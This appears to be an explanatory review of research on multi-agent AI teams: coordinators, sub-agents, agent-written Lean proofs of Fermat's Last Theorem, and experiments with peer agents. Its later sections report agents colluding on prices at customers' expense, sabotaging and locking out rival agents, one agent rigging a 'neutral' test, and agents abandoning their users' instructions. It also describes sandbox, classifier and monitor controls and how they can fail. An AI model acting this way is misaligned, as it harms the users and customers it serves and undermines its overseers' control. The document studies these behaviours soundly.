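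1. The coordinator starts a sub-agent with a subgoal, some background, a set of tools and a maximum number of steps. The sub-agent has to arrange a meeting with a supplier on Tuesday, using email and a calendar, in at most 30 steps.
2. The sub-agent works as usual. At each step it either uses a tool or sends the coordinator one of three kinds of message: submit, revise or stop.
3. The supplier replies that only a video call on Thursday is possible. The sub-agent has no tool for video calls, so it pauses and sends a revise message. The message describes its progress and the obstacle, names the change it wants, and includes the supplier's email as evidence.
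4. The coordinator can change the subgoal, the background, the tools or the number of steps, or it can end the sub-agent. Here it moves the meeting to Thursday and adds a video tool.
5. The harness adds the change to the sub-agent's history, much like the result of a tool call. The sub-agent continues from where it paused, with everything it had already found out.
6. The sub-agent submits its result when it finishes, or sends a stop message if it concludes that its line of work leads nowhere.

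The sub-agent chooses when to request a change, but Feng and colleagues still have the coordinator decide what to grant because it sees the whole task.

They also give a short mathematical argument for asking early. Suppose a sub-agent needs at least *H* steps to work coherently, the coordinator can change the brief only when the sub-agent ends, and a problem is equally likely to appear at any step. If the problem does lasting damage unless someone fixes it within *δ* steps, then

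probability of a timely fix ≤ *δ*/*H*.

If a sub-agent takes 40 steps and a problem needs attention within 5, the probability that the problem gets attention in time is at most 12.5%, because only problems in the last 5 steps are caught soon enough. This assumes that a blocked sub-agent continues to the end. In practice, it might stop early and report the problem, which would bring the coordinator in sooner, but a replacement would start without its history.

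### What asking for changes gained

Feng and colleagues tested PORCHESTRA on GAIA, SWE-bench Verified and GAIA2. In GAIA2, agents use simulated applications in which conditions change as they work, for example when a reply to an email alters the goal. They compared PORCHESTRA with two single agents (ReAct and Mini-SWE), two systems that fix the team before work begins (Skill-MAS and AutoAgents), and three that can reorganise it when a sub-agent finishes or an error occurs (MAS², Orchestra-o1 and AOrchestra). Gemini 3 Flash coordinated the teams, while the sub-agents ran on three different models. Each table cell gives the best alternative's score, then PORCHESTRA's.

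| Sub-agents' model | GAIA | GAIA2 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.6% → 71.5% | 39.8% → 47.7% | 70% → 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.4% → 78.2% | 46.9% → 53.9% | 76% → 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.2% → 77.6% | 44.5% → 55.5% | 78% → 79% |

PORCHESTRA had the highest score in all nine comparisons, with an average relative gain of 9.1%. The gain was about 20% on GAIA2, 6% on GAIA and just over 1% on SWE-bench Verified. These differences are roughly what one would expect if the gain comes from adapting to changes, since a bug report usually stays the same while an agent works on it.

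PORCHESTRA's gain on tasks that specifically test adaptability is uncertain because there were few such tasks. The scores are consistent with a total of 32. If there were 32, PORCHESTRA solved 14 with DeepSeek V3.2, compared with 8 for the best alternative. Its lead was smaller with DeepSeek V4 Flash (15 to 12) and Gemini (10 to 9). AutoAgents, which can't change its team after the start, solved none with any of the three models.

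A second experiment supports the explanation more directly. Feng and colleagues randomly took tools away from sub-agents mid-task. When sub-agents could ask for help, they recovered 92% of the time, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. In other versions, the coordinator checked on the sub-agents every 5, 10 or 20 steps. Checking more often led to more recoveries and shorter delays, but cost more. On GAIA2, frequent checks helped with adaptability tasks but could interrupt sub-agents that were doing well, which lowered overall success. Waiting for an error message also worked poorly, because a brief can go out of date without any tool reporting an error.

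With DeepSeek V4 Flash on GAIA2, PORCHESTRA scored 11 points higher than the single ReAct agent and cost 36% less, whereas the teams in Vals AI's test all cost more than single agents. Feng and colleagues attribute the saving partly to GAIA2's large set of tools. Each sub-agent gets only the tools relevant to its part of the task, so it has less text to reread at every step.

It is unclear whether stronger sub-agents make better use of this freedom. AOrchestra is a useful comparison because its coordinator also configures each sub-agent but can't change the configuration midway. When sub-agents ran on one of the two stronger models instead of DeepSeek V3.2, PORCHESTRA's lead over AOrchestra fell from 11.5 points to about 2 on GAIA but grew from 7.9 to more than 12 on GAIA2.

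The test also leaves out commercial products. A Claude Code sub-agent that returns early with a question and then resumes could get some of the same benefit. PORCHESTRA's lead over Claude Code may therefore be smaller than its lead over systems that start a new sub-agent each time.

### Training the coordinator on its sub-agents' requests

A sub-agent's request for changes can also reveal a mistake by the coordinator, and Feng and colleagues use such requests for training. After each message from a sub-agent, a model judges whether the coordinator's earlier decision caused the problem, for example by setting an ambiguous subgoal. If the problem arose because the user later changed the requirements, they don't use the message for this part of the training.

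When the coordinator was at fault, the model writes a short hint about what it should have done differently. The coordinator then faces the original decision again with the hint in its context, which usually changes the probabilities of its possible choices. Training moves the coordinator's probabilities without the hint closer to those with it. In this way the coordinator acts as its own teacher, and no stronger model is necessary at this stage. The quantity that training minimises combines these hints with the final result:

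*L* = *L*(result) + *λ* · *L*(hints).

The first term makes decisions from successful runs more likely, the second measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and *λ* sets the weight of the hints. The hints give the coordinator more information about individual decisions than a final score alone would, which makes credit assignment easier.

The trained coordinator was Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. It first learned by imitating recorded runs from a stronger coordinator.

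| Training of the small coordinator | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 29.7% |
| Imitation | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Imitation, then hints only | 75.8% | 46.1% |
| Imitation, then final results only | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Imitation, then both | 77.9% | 49.2% |

Hints and final results helped about equally, and combining them helped more. Removing the hints lowered the score by 7.8 points on the adaptability tasks and 7.9 points on tasks that depend on timing. AOrchestra with the same small coordinator, trained by imitation and then on final results, reached 72.7% and 40.0%. PORCHESTRA with equivalent training scored 3.4 and 6.1 points higher, so part of its advantage came from how its agents communicate.

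### Fermat's Last Theorem, first with a researcher's direction

Larger projects test whether a team can organise its own work for days, which is a different kind of freedom. Anthropic has had two teams write computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. To formalise the proof in Lean, an author has to write out even the steps that mathematicians skip.

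Anthropic published the first complete formalization in September 2026. Dozens of agents had worked on it for 11 days in August, running on an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They used about 6 billion output tokens and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people gave the agents the one-line statement of the theorem but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who directed the work, occasionally set priorities with instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon." The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's statements, and proved them.

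The agents were also free to disagree. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's plan for a lemma, and the other checked and dropped its route. On the fourth day, an agent found that a lemma another agent had expected to take days depended on a result estimated at months in the project's plan. Their forecasts could also be too cautious. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but the agents proved the last part that evening.

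Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made progress at first, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, a Columbia University lab that Peng belongs to, adds that they duplicated work. No context window could hold thousands of related theorems, and an agent that chose its own next task could not reliably tell which pieces others had finished. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

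The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators built for formalizing mathematics. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller ones it depends on. An agent can split a difficult statement, and other agents can look up which unproved pieces are ready to work on. Each agent needs to understand only its own piece, because the graph records the overall state.

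Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, which helps agents find existing results instead of proving them again. The platform stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up checking and lets many agents work without editing the same file.

DAPLab concludes that an agent's environment matters as much as the model. DAPLab has an interest in that conclusion because it is the home of Prove2Me, and its evidence comes from one project, compared before and after a change of harness. But its account of the failures is plausible, since agents in the textbook project had similar trouble.

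### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that in November a second team reproduced the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. The team had one lead and 999 helpers, all running on an early version of Fable 5.2.

| | September publication | November publication |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 | Early version of Fable 5.2 |
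| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Direction during the run | Occasional priorities from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
| Shared record | Prove2Me's graph of statements | A Git repository and a database |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About a third as many |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About a seventh as long |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |

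Each agent had a command line, a file editor, Lean and its own branch of the code. The shared database ran on Postgres, a widely used general-purpose program. Anthropic chose this kind of database because it can handle simultaneous changes from 1,000 agents and Claude can already use it. The agents used it to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work, which covers some of what Prove2Me did for the first team.

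Anthropic told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts. It told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. It gave no other advice on how to organise the team or prove the theorem.

The second team therefore had more freedom from people, but its helpers didn't clearly have more freedom from their coordinator. Agents in the first project used the graph to decide what to prove next, while those in the second had instructions to wait for assignments.

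Agents also competed less for computing resources in the 1,000-agent run, because each had its own small virtual machine. Anthropic had earlier put whole teams on one shared machine, but more than half of its runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

### Why the two runs aren't a clean test

The second run used a newer model and was about nine times as fast as the first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the proof, "in 30 hours", among the models' achievements. But the number of agents and the tools also changed, and any of the three changes could have shortened the run.

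The second team also started with more material. The first had to work out its own intermediate statements, although it could build on existing libraries and a published plan for part of the proof. The second got a list of 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), each with a one-line description. It also got the definitions those statements use and a one-sentence sketch of the classical route. With a good list of milestones, a coordinator doesn't have to make the first division of the problem, which is some of its hardest work.

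The second team also received 47 lemmas that the first had already proved. That is a tiny share of the roughly 29,500 theorems in the first proof, but proving a lemma can take anything from a short calculation to weeks of work, so the count is a poor measure of how much effort the lemmas saved.

The clearest advantage of using 1,000 agents instead of dozens is speed. The fall in output tokens is more interesting, since adding agents usually increases token use. A better model may have written shorter proofs, but the milestones and lemmas would also have saved tokens.

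A cleaner test would give both models the same number of agents and the same starting material, and run each model with both sets of tools. If Fable 5.2 did equally well with a plain database and with Prove2Me, while the older model needed Prove2Me, that would be good evidence that stronger models can organise themselves with less specialised support. The November run shows only that one strong model can do this job with general tools and a substantial head start.

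### Limits on access and review of actions

Martin describes the November run as a test of teams working within safety boundaries. Three kinds of control limited what the agents could do, whatever the lead told them.

The first limit was on access. Each virtual machine was a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet connection. It could reach only a gateway that passed requests to the model, the code repository and the database. An access limit works without anyone predicting or judging what an agent will do, but it also blocks harmless actions, such as looking up a published paper.

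Within the sandbox, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) checked every command and file edit before it ran, and either allowed or blocked it. Checking each action permits more than a general ban on commands would, but the classifier can delay useful work with a false alarm or miss a harmful action.

A separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. It couldn't prevent the first harmful action, but a later review can in principle find patterns across many actions that aren't visible in any single command. Martin says no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents. As with Cursor's reviewers, the layers help most if each catches problems the others miss.

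Large teams of agents need automatic review. If each of 1,000 agents ran one command a minute for 28.7 hours, the team would run about 1.7 million commands. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take a person almost 4,800 hours.

Anthropic could leave the agents free to choose their methods partly because a computer can check the result. A helper could try any approach on its own branch, but a grader checked what it submitted to the shared version. Lean rejects a faulty proof no matter which agent wrote it or how confident the agent's report sounds.

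Even so, Lean can't check whether an intermediate statement is the one the project needs, and agents can waste days trying to prove a false one. In the first project, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. A coordinator that gives its sub-agents the same freedom in web research has no equivalent of Lean, so it has to judge their reports by reading them and checking the sources.

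## Can capable models work together without a coordinator?

If capable models can divide work and settle disputes among themselves, the split between coordinator and sub-agent may gradually disappear. Claude Code's agent teams are a step in this direction, but developers still usually appoint a leader. The 1,000-agent team that Martin describes had a leader, so we can't tell from its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem whether it needed one.

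Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments with more equal teams. It argues that agents already work together well when one can use another like a tool, as a coordinator uses a sub-agent, but struggle more when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

### A shared search for security flaws

In one experiment, Anthropic started 45 agents, gave each its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents could talk on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings. No agent assigned the work, though a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each with its own section of the code to search.

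The table gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview. The last row is approximate because Anthropic reports only that roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the programs' core directories.

| Arrangement | Flaws found | Tokens | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 310,000 |
| Cooperating group, all code | 266 | 27 million | 102,000 |
| Cooperating group, core code only | about 133 | 27 million | 203,000 |

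The group seems to have used a third as many tokens per flaw as the independent agents, but much of this apparent advantage probably came from choosing where to search. The independent agents were told to search only the core directories, while the group could look anywhere. When Anthropic counted only the group's flaws in the core code, it judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. An agent working alone could also have been allowed to choose where to search.

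The cooperating group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, with 12 found by both, for a total of 275 different flaws. The group missed 9 of the flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Agents in the group also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this kind of cooperation to eventually beat uncoordinated search. For now, its success depends heavily on the model, since a cooperating group running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

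Searching for flaws is an easy job for peers because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil another's work. The experiment also didn't include a team with a coordinator, so it can't show whether having one would have helped.

### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic then gave agents a job in which they depended on each other. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based, open-world fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each group had a forum and a shared code repository. One version of the prompt told the agents only to form teams. Another listed the kinds of team to form, such as programming, art direction and play-testing. A third named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

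The three prompts made little difference. All the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, their interfaces made no sense and they were very hard to learn. With results this poor, even a useful coordinator might not have made a visible difference. Adding a chief executive was also a weak test of hierarchy, because only the prompt changed. Cursor's planners, by contrast, work in a harness designed around them.

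The five models cooperated in very different ways. Anthropic measured how many pull requests (proposed sets of changes) the agents merged into the shared program, and how much they worked on the same files. The second measure, code sharing, is 0 for an agent that works only on files no other agent touches and close to 1 for an agent that mostly makes small contributions to other agents' files. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another of the same length, and other agents wrote the rest. Weighting the other agents' share of each file by the agent's own share gives a code sharing score of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

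Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the two oldest models, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. With 80 agents, the Sonnet team opened 876 pull requests and the Opus team opened 980. The agents abandoned many of these after they conflicted with each other. The share of pull requests that merged fell steeply as these teams grew.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. This is a reasonable way to divide a job whose parts are independent, but it works less well when the parts need shared code. For example, the team rebuilding Lua left out a function that two of its libraries needed. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and merged it. Sonnet 5 was the newest of the five models but belongs to a less capable class than Mythos, so skill at sharing code doesn't simply follow from general ability.

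### Why copies of a model choose alike

A model turns its context into a probability for each possible next token. Copies with the same weights and context compute the same probabilities, so at first only the random choice of tokens can make them differ. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents on one model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". We would expect about that many if the model gave this name a probability of 60%. Thirty human programmers would be very unlikely to choose the same name so often.

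Anthropic saw the same thing in other tests. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a group had to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures that they could have warned each other about.

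Similarity limits how much extra copies can add. If *n* agents estimate the same quantity and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average from

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.2, 45 agents are worth about 4.6 independent ones, and no number of copies is worth more than 5.

Agents without a coordinator can also overload the resources they share. In one test, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. One agent polling too often would have been a nuisance, but all of them did it. Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on rules, but adds that this depends on their prompts and on how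 inclined the model is to cooperate.

Some kinds of agreement become easier when agents think alike. In an Anthropic experiment, agents acting as sellers coordinated without a leader, at their customers' expense. The three to eight competing agents had the same wholesale cost and were told to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

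A coordinator makes copies of a model behave differently by giving each one a different brief, and therefore a different context. Peers need another source of difference, such as starting at different times or claiming tasks from a list. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

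### Facts that only one agent has

Agents with different contexts have to combine what they know. Anthropic tested this with "hidden profile" tasks, which, according to *Consilience* (2026), social psychologists introduced in the 1980s to study human groups. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three facts in favour of the first candidate, and each also knows a different fact in favour of the second. Each agent alone has more evidence for the first candidate, but together they have four facts for the second and three for the first.

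In Anthropic's version, groups of four discussed decisions such as whom to hire or which property to buy, then voted. In 400 runs per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts everyone shared pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

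The single agent's score shows that the other models could reason from the facts, so their groups failed at sharing the facts or giving them enough weight. HiddenBench, an independent set of 65 such tasks, uses the same comparison. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), one agent with complete information can solve every task, and its score is the upper limit for the group. Human groups have the same difficulty. *Consilience* cites a meta-analysis in which they spent much more time on facts that everyone knew than on facts that only one member knew.

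If all the facts fit into one context, one agent should make the decision. A group is more useful when the facts don't fit or some are private. Adding a coordinator doesn't guarantee that the decision will take every important fact into account, since a sub-agent can leave the decisive one out of its report.

Agents also have trouble deferring to a peer who knows more. In Pappu, El and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of four agents on different models held four rounds of discussion and then took a majority vote. On five benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% lower than their best member. Telling a team which member was the expert didn't close the gap, whereas human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's answer and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse.

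This habit of compromise helps protect teams from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one member to sabotage its team, the team's performance hardly fell. Making agents trust each other more would help them use hidden facts and expert knowledge, but it would also make them easier to deceive. In a separate test of how easily agents are deceived, Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. So Mythos 5 didn't do well on hidden facts just by believing whatever its peers told it.

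### Instructions that conflict

Peers may also have incompatible goals. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to translate one Python program, each into a different language. The agents didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model, for four hours each time. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to undo each other's work and lock each other out.

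With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on a way to end the conflict. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting out the others or with no settlement. Anthropic thinks these older models kept escalating because they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide.

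In some Mythos runs that ended in a truce, one agent had first won by force, then reversed what it had done and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated, and that they can take forceful action more quickly.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which language performed best, and the losers gave up the project. The agent working in Rust had looked for a test that would seem neutral but Rust would probably win. The losing agents also abandoned their users' instructions because of an agreement that no user had made. In a hierarchy, they could have reported the contradiction to a coordinator, but the coordinator would also have had to ask a person which language to use.

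### Studies of flat and hierarchical teams

Except for the chief executive prompt, Anthropic's experiments don't compare peers with a hierarchy. Several independent studies make that comparison or a similar one, but their results conflict, partly because they remove different things when they remove the hierarchy.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents 20 small programming tasks to complete. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In one experiment, each agent received its tasks in advance, while in the other, the agents talked to each other and chose their own.

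| Median result | Tasks assigned in advance | Tasks chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The teams that chose their own tasks were typically slower than a single agent. Their members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's files, and started on functions before the parts they depended on existed. They also spent more rounds sending messages without finishing anything. Communication takes more work as a team grows, because 5 agents form 10 pairs and 50 form 1,225. A coordinator with 49 sub-agents needs only 49 connections. Letting agents choose their own tasks did reduce the time they spent waiting for slow teammates, since a fast agent could take over unfinished work.

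However, the teams with assigned tasks had no coordinating model. The researchers divided the work, so this used none of the teams' time or tokens, and they knew in advance which tasks depended on which. A coordinating model has to work out the division and the dependencies, and can get them wrong, so the study probably overstates the advantage of a hierarchy.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark, tests whether two peers can make compatible changes to one program. Each agent adds a different feature, and the two can message each other at any time. Agents running GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. Messaging reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. Many messages were vague or came too late, and agents sometimes broke promises about what they would change.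 These models are from 2025, and newer ones may cooperate better, as Sonnet 5 did on the fantasy game.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared a coordinator with three freer arrangements. The tasks were invented business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. Another model scored each solution between 0.25 and 1. The first column of scores comes from a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents, and the second from a later test with 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents.

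| Arrangement | Pilot | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinator assigns roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Agents work in a fixed order, see all earlier results and choose their own roles | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Agents announce their intended roles, then all decide at once | 0.510 | – |
| Agents see only which roles others took in past tasks, then all decide at once | 0.503 | – |

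The fixed order beat the coordinator by about 14% in the later test, and by about 12% with two other models. But the coordinator clearly beat both arrangements where agents decided simultaneously. Agents that decide at the same time can easily pick the same role, as one would expect of copies. An agent that can read what the others have already done can look for what is missing.

Agents in the fixed order had the finished work of everyone before them, while those under the coordinator worked in parallel without seeing each other's results. The comparison therefore doesn't show that freedom caused the better performance, since a coordinator that passed on the same results might have done as well. Working in sequence is also slower. If each of 16 agents needs a minute, the fixed order takes 16 minutes, while the coordinated team needs about two.

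Dochkina also argues that only strong models benefit from choosing their own roles. In one test, choosing roles instead of having them fixed raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% but lowered the score of GLM-5, a weaker open model, by 9.6%. Sonnet agents more often stayed out of tasks where they had little to add (8.6% of the time, against 0.8% for GLM-5). This is weak evidence for a general capability threshold, because it comes from two models, and GLM-5 also did better in the fixed order than under a coordinator.

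A coordinator's authority can matter separately from its plan. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared two teams of LLM agents that each wrote one report on each of 43 gaming laptops. Both teams used the same models in the same roles: researcher, analyst, writer, critic and manager. The manager could send work back for revision up to twice in the hierarchical team, but could only comment and pass the work on in the flat team.

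The flat team's reports scored slightly higher for usefulness, at 4.72 out of 5 against 4.62, and the hierarchical team used 51.5% more tokens. The difference appeared during revision, as the hierarchical team's drafts were about the same as the flat team's reports before the manager intervened. When the manager demanded changes, the writer usually kept most of the text and added qualifications, so the final reports contained 53% more words such as "may" and "could". In the 11 runs where the manager sent nothing back, its authority did no measurable harm.

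The evidence for the extra cost is stronger than the evidence for the loss of quality, which comes from five models' scores. Two human judges preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 comparisons, just over half. Agachan and colleagues recommend that a manager demand revisions only when a check fails, for example because a claim doesn't match the source. Both of their teams had a manager and a fixed order of work, so the study tests one of a coordinator's powers and provides little evidence about working without a coordinator.

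An older comparison, *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025), also favours flat teams. It tested teams of small models, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, on short reasoning questions. In flat teams, the agents debated and took a majority vote, while in hierarchical teams a leader gave instructions and made the final decision. Flat teams scored 5.26 percentage points higher on average, though the difference was significant on only two of the four sets of questions. Each agent could answer such questions by itself, so a leader had no real work to divide.

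*Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) takes from research on human teams the idea that a leader adds value only by supplying something the team would otherwise lack. This idea helps explain these results. A leader can supply a good division of the work when agents have to avoid making conflicting changes to shared code, but has less to add when they already work in a fixed order or answer the same question.

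### Leaders that nobody appointed

Agents could also agree on a plan by following the majority. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) measured how large a group can get before this stops working. An agent sees the opinions of the others and adopts one of two options with probability

*P* = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1],

where *m* is the average opinion, from −1 to 1, and *β* is how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the agents favour an option, so that *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 3, each agent that reconsiders picks that option with a probability of 77%, and the majority grows. If *β* is 0.5, the probability is only 55%, and the majority shrinks. The group can reach a stable consensus only if *β* is greater than 1.

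*β* falls as groups get larger. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-examined the result and reports that *β* reached 1 at about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B, while more capable models still reached consensus in groups of around 1,000. The original paper puts the limit for human groups at about 200 people. The newer paper argues that the limit depends on how well a model perceives the group's opinion. Stronger models should therefore find it easier to agree without a leader. But the agents only had to agree, and the hidden-profile tasks show how easily a group can agree on the wrong option.

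Training may also help. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents without a coordinator learned to work together by bidding. On a task that involved crafting an iron pickaxe, they earned an average reward of 41.5, compared with 25.4 for the best of three other ways of organising the same agents. The agents had already learned their other skills in the bidding system, which may have given that system an advantage.

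Without such training, a group of peers may create a leader. *Agents in Games*, published by the startup investor Y Combinator in October 2026, describes 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol that spent three hours in Minecraft. Their only goal was to "Build a thriving civilization." They had a shared workspace, private messages and a directory of all the agents, but no assigned roles.

Ada, the first agent listed in the directory, became the leader. Other agents asked it for approval, and it wrote a plan for the colony in the shared workspace. Another agent, Ines, took charge of rationing food and kept a record of who needed it. The group developed written rules and permits, and sent about 5,900 messages, roughly one per agent every 90 seconds.

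All 50 agents ran on the same model, so Ada had no obvious qualification except being first in the list. The agents probably chose it because, as copies, they again thought alike. Each needed someone to ask, and the first name was an easy pick. This time the similarity was useful, because the group could settle on a leader without a debate, and any of the copies would have been about as suitable.

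The colony didn't thrive. Its members cut down almost every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds, and 22 of the run's 34 deaths happened during the first night. Agents that died came back and lost only their equipment, but the group still grew more cautious over time. After the third night, Ada told the others to stop optional building and distant exploration and to wait in lit shelters until they had short, productive tasks. Y Combinator describes only one run, and the other agents had grown cautious too, so it is unclear how much Ada's orders changed what they did.
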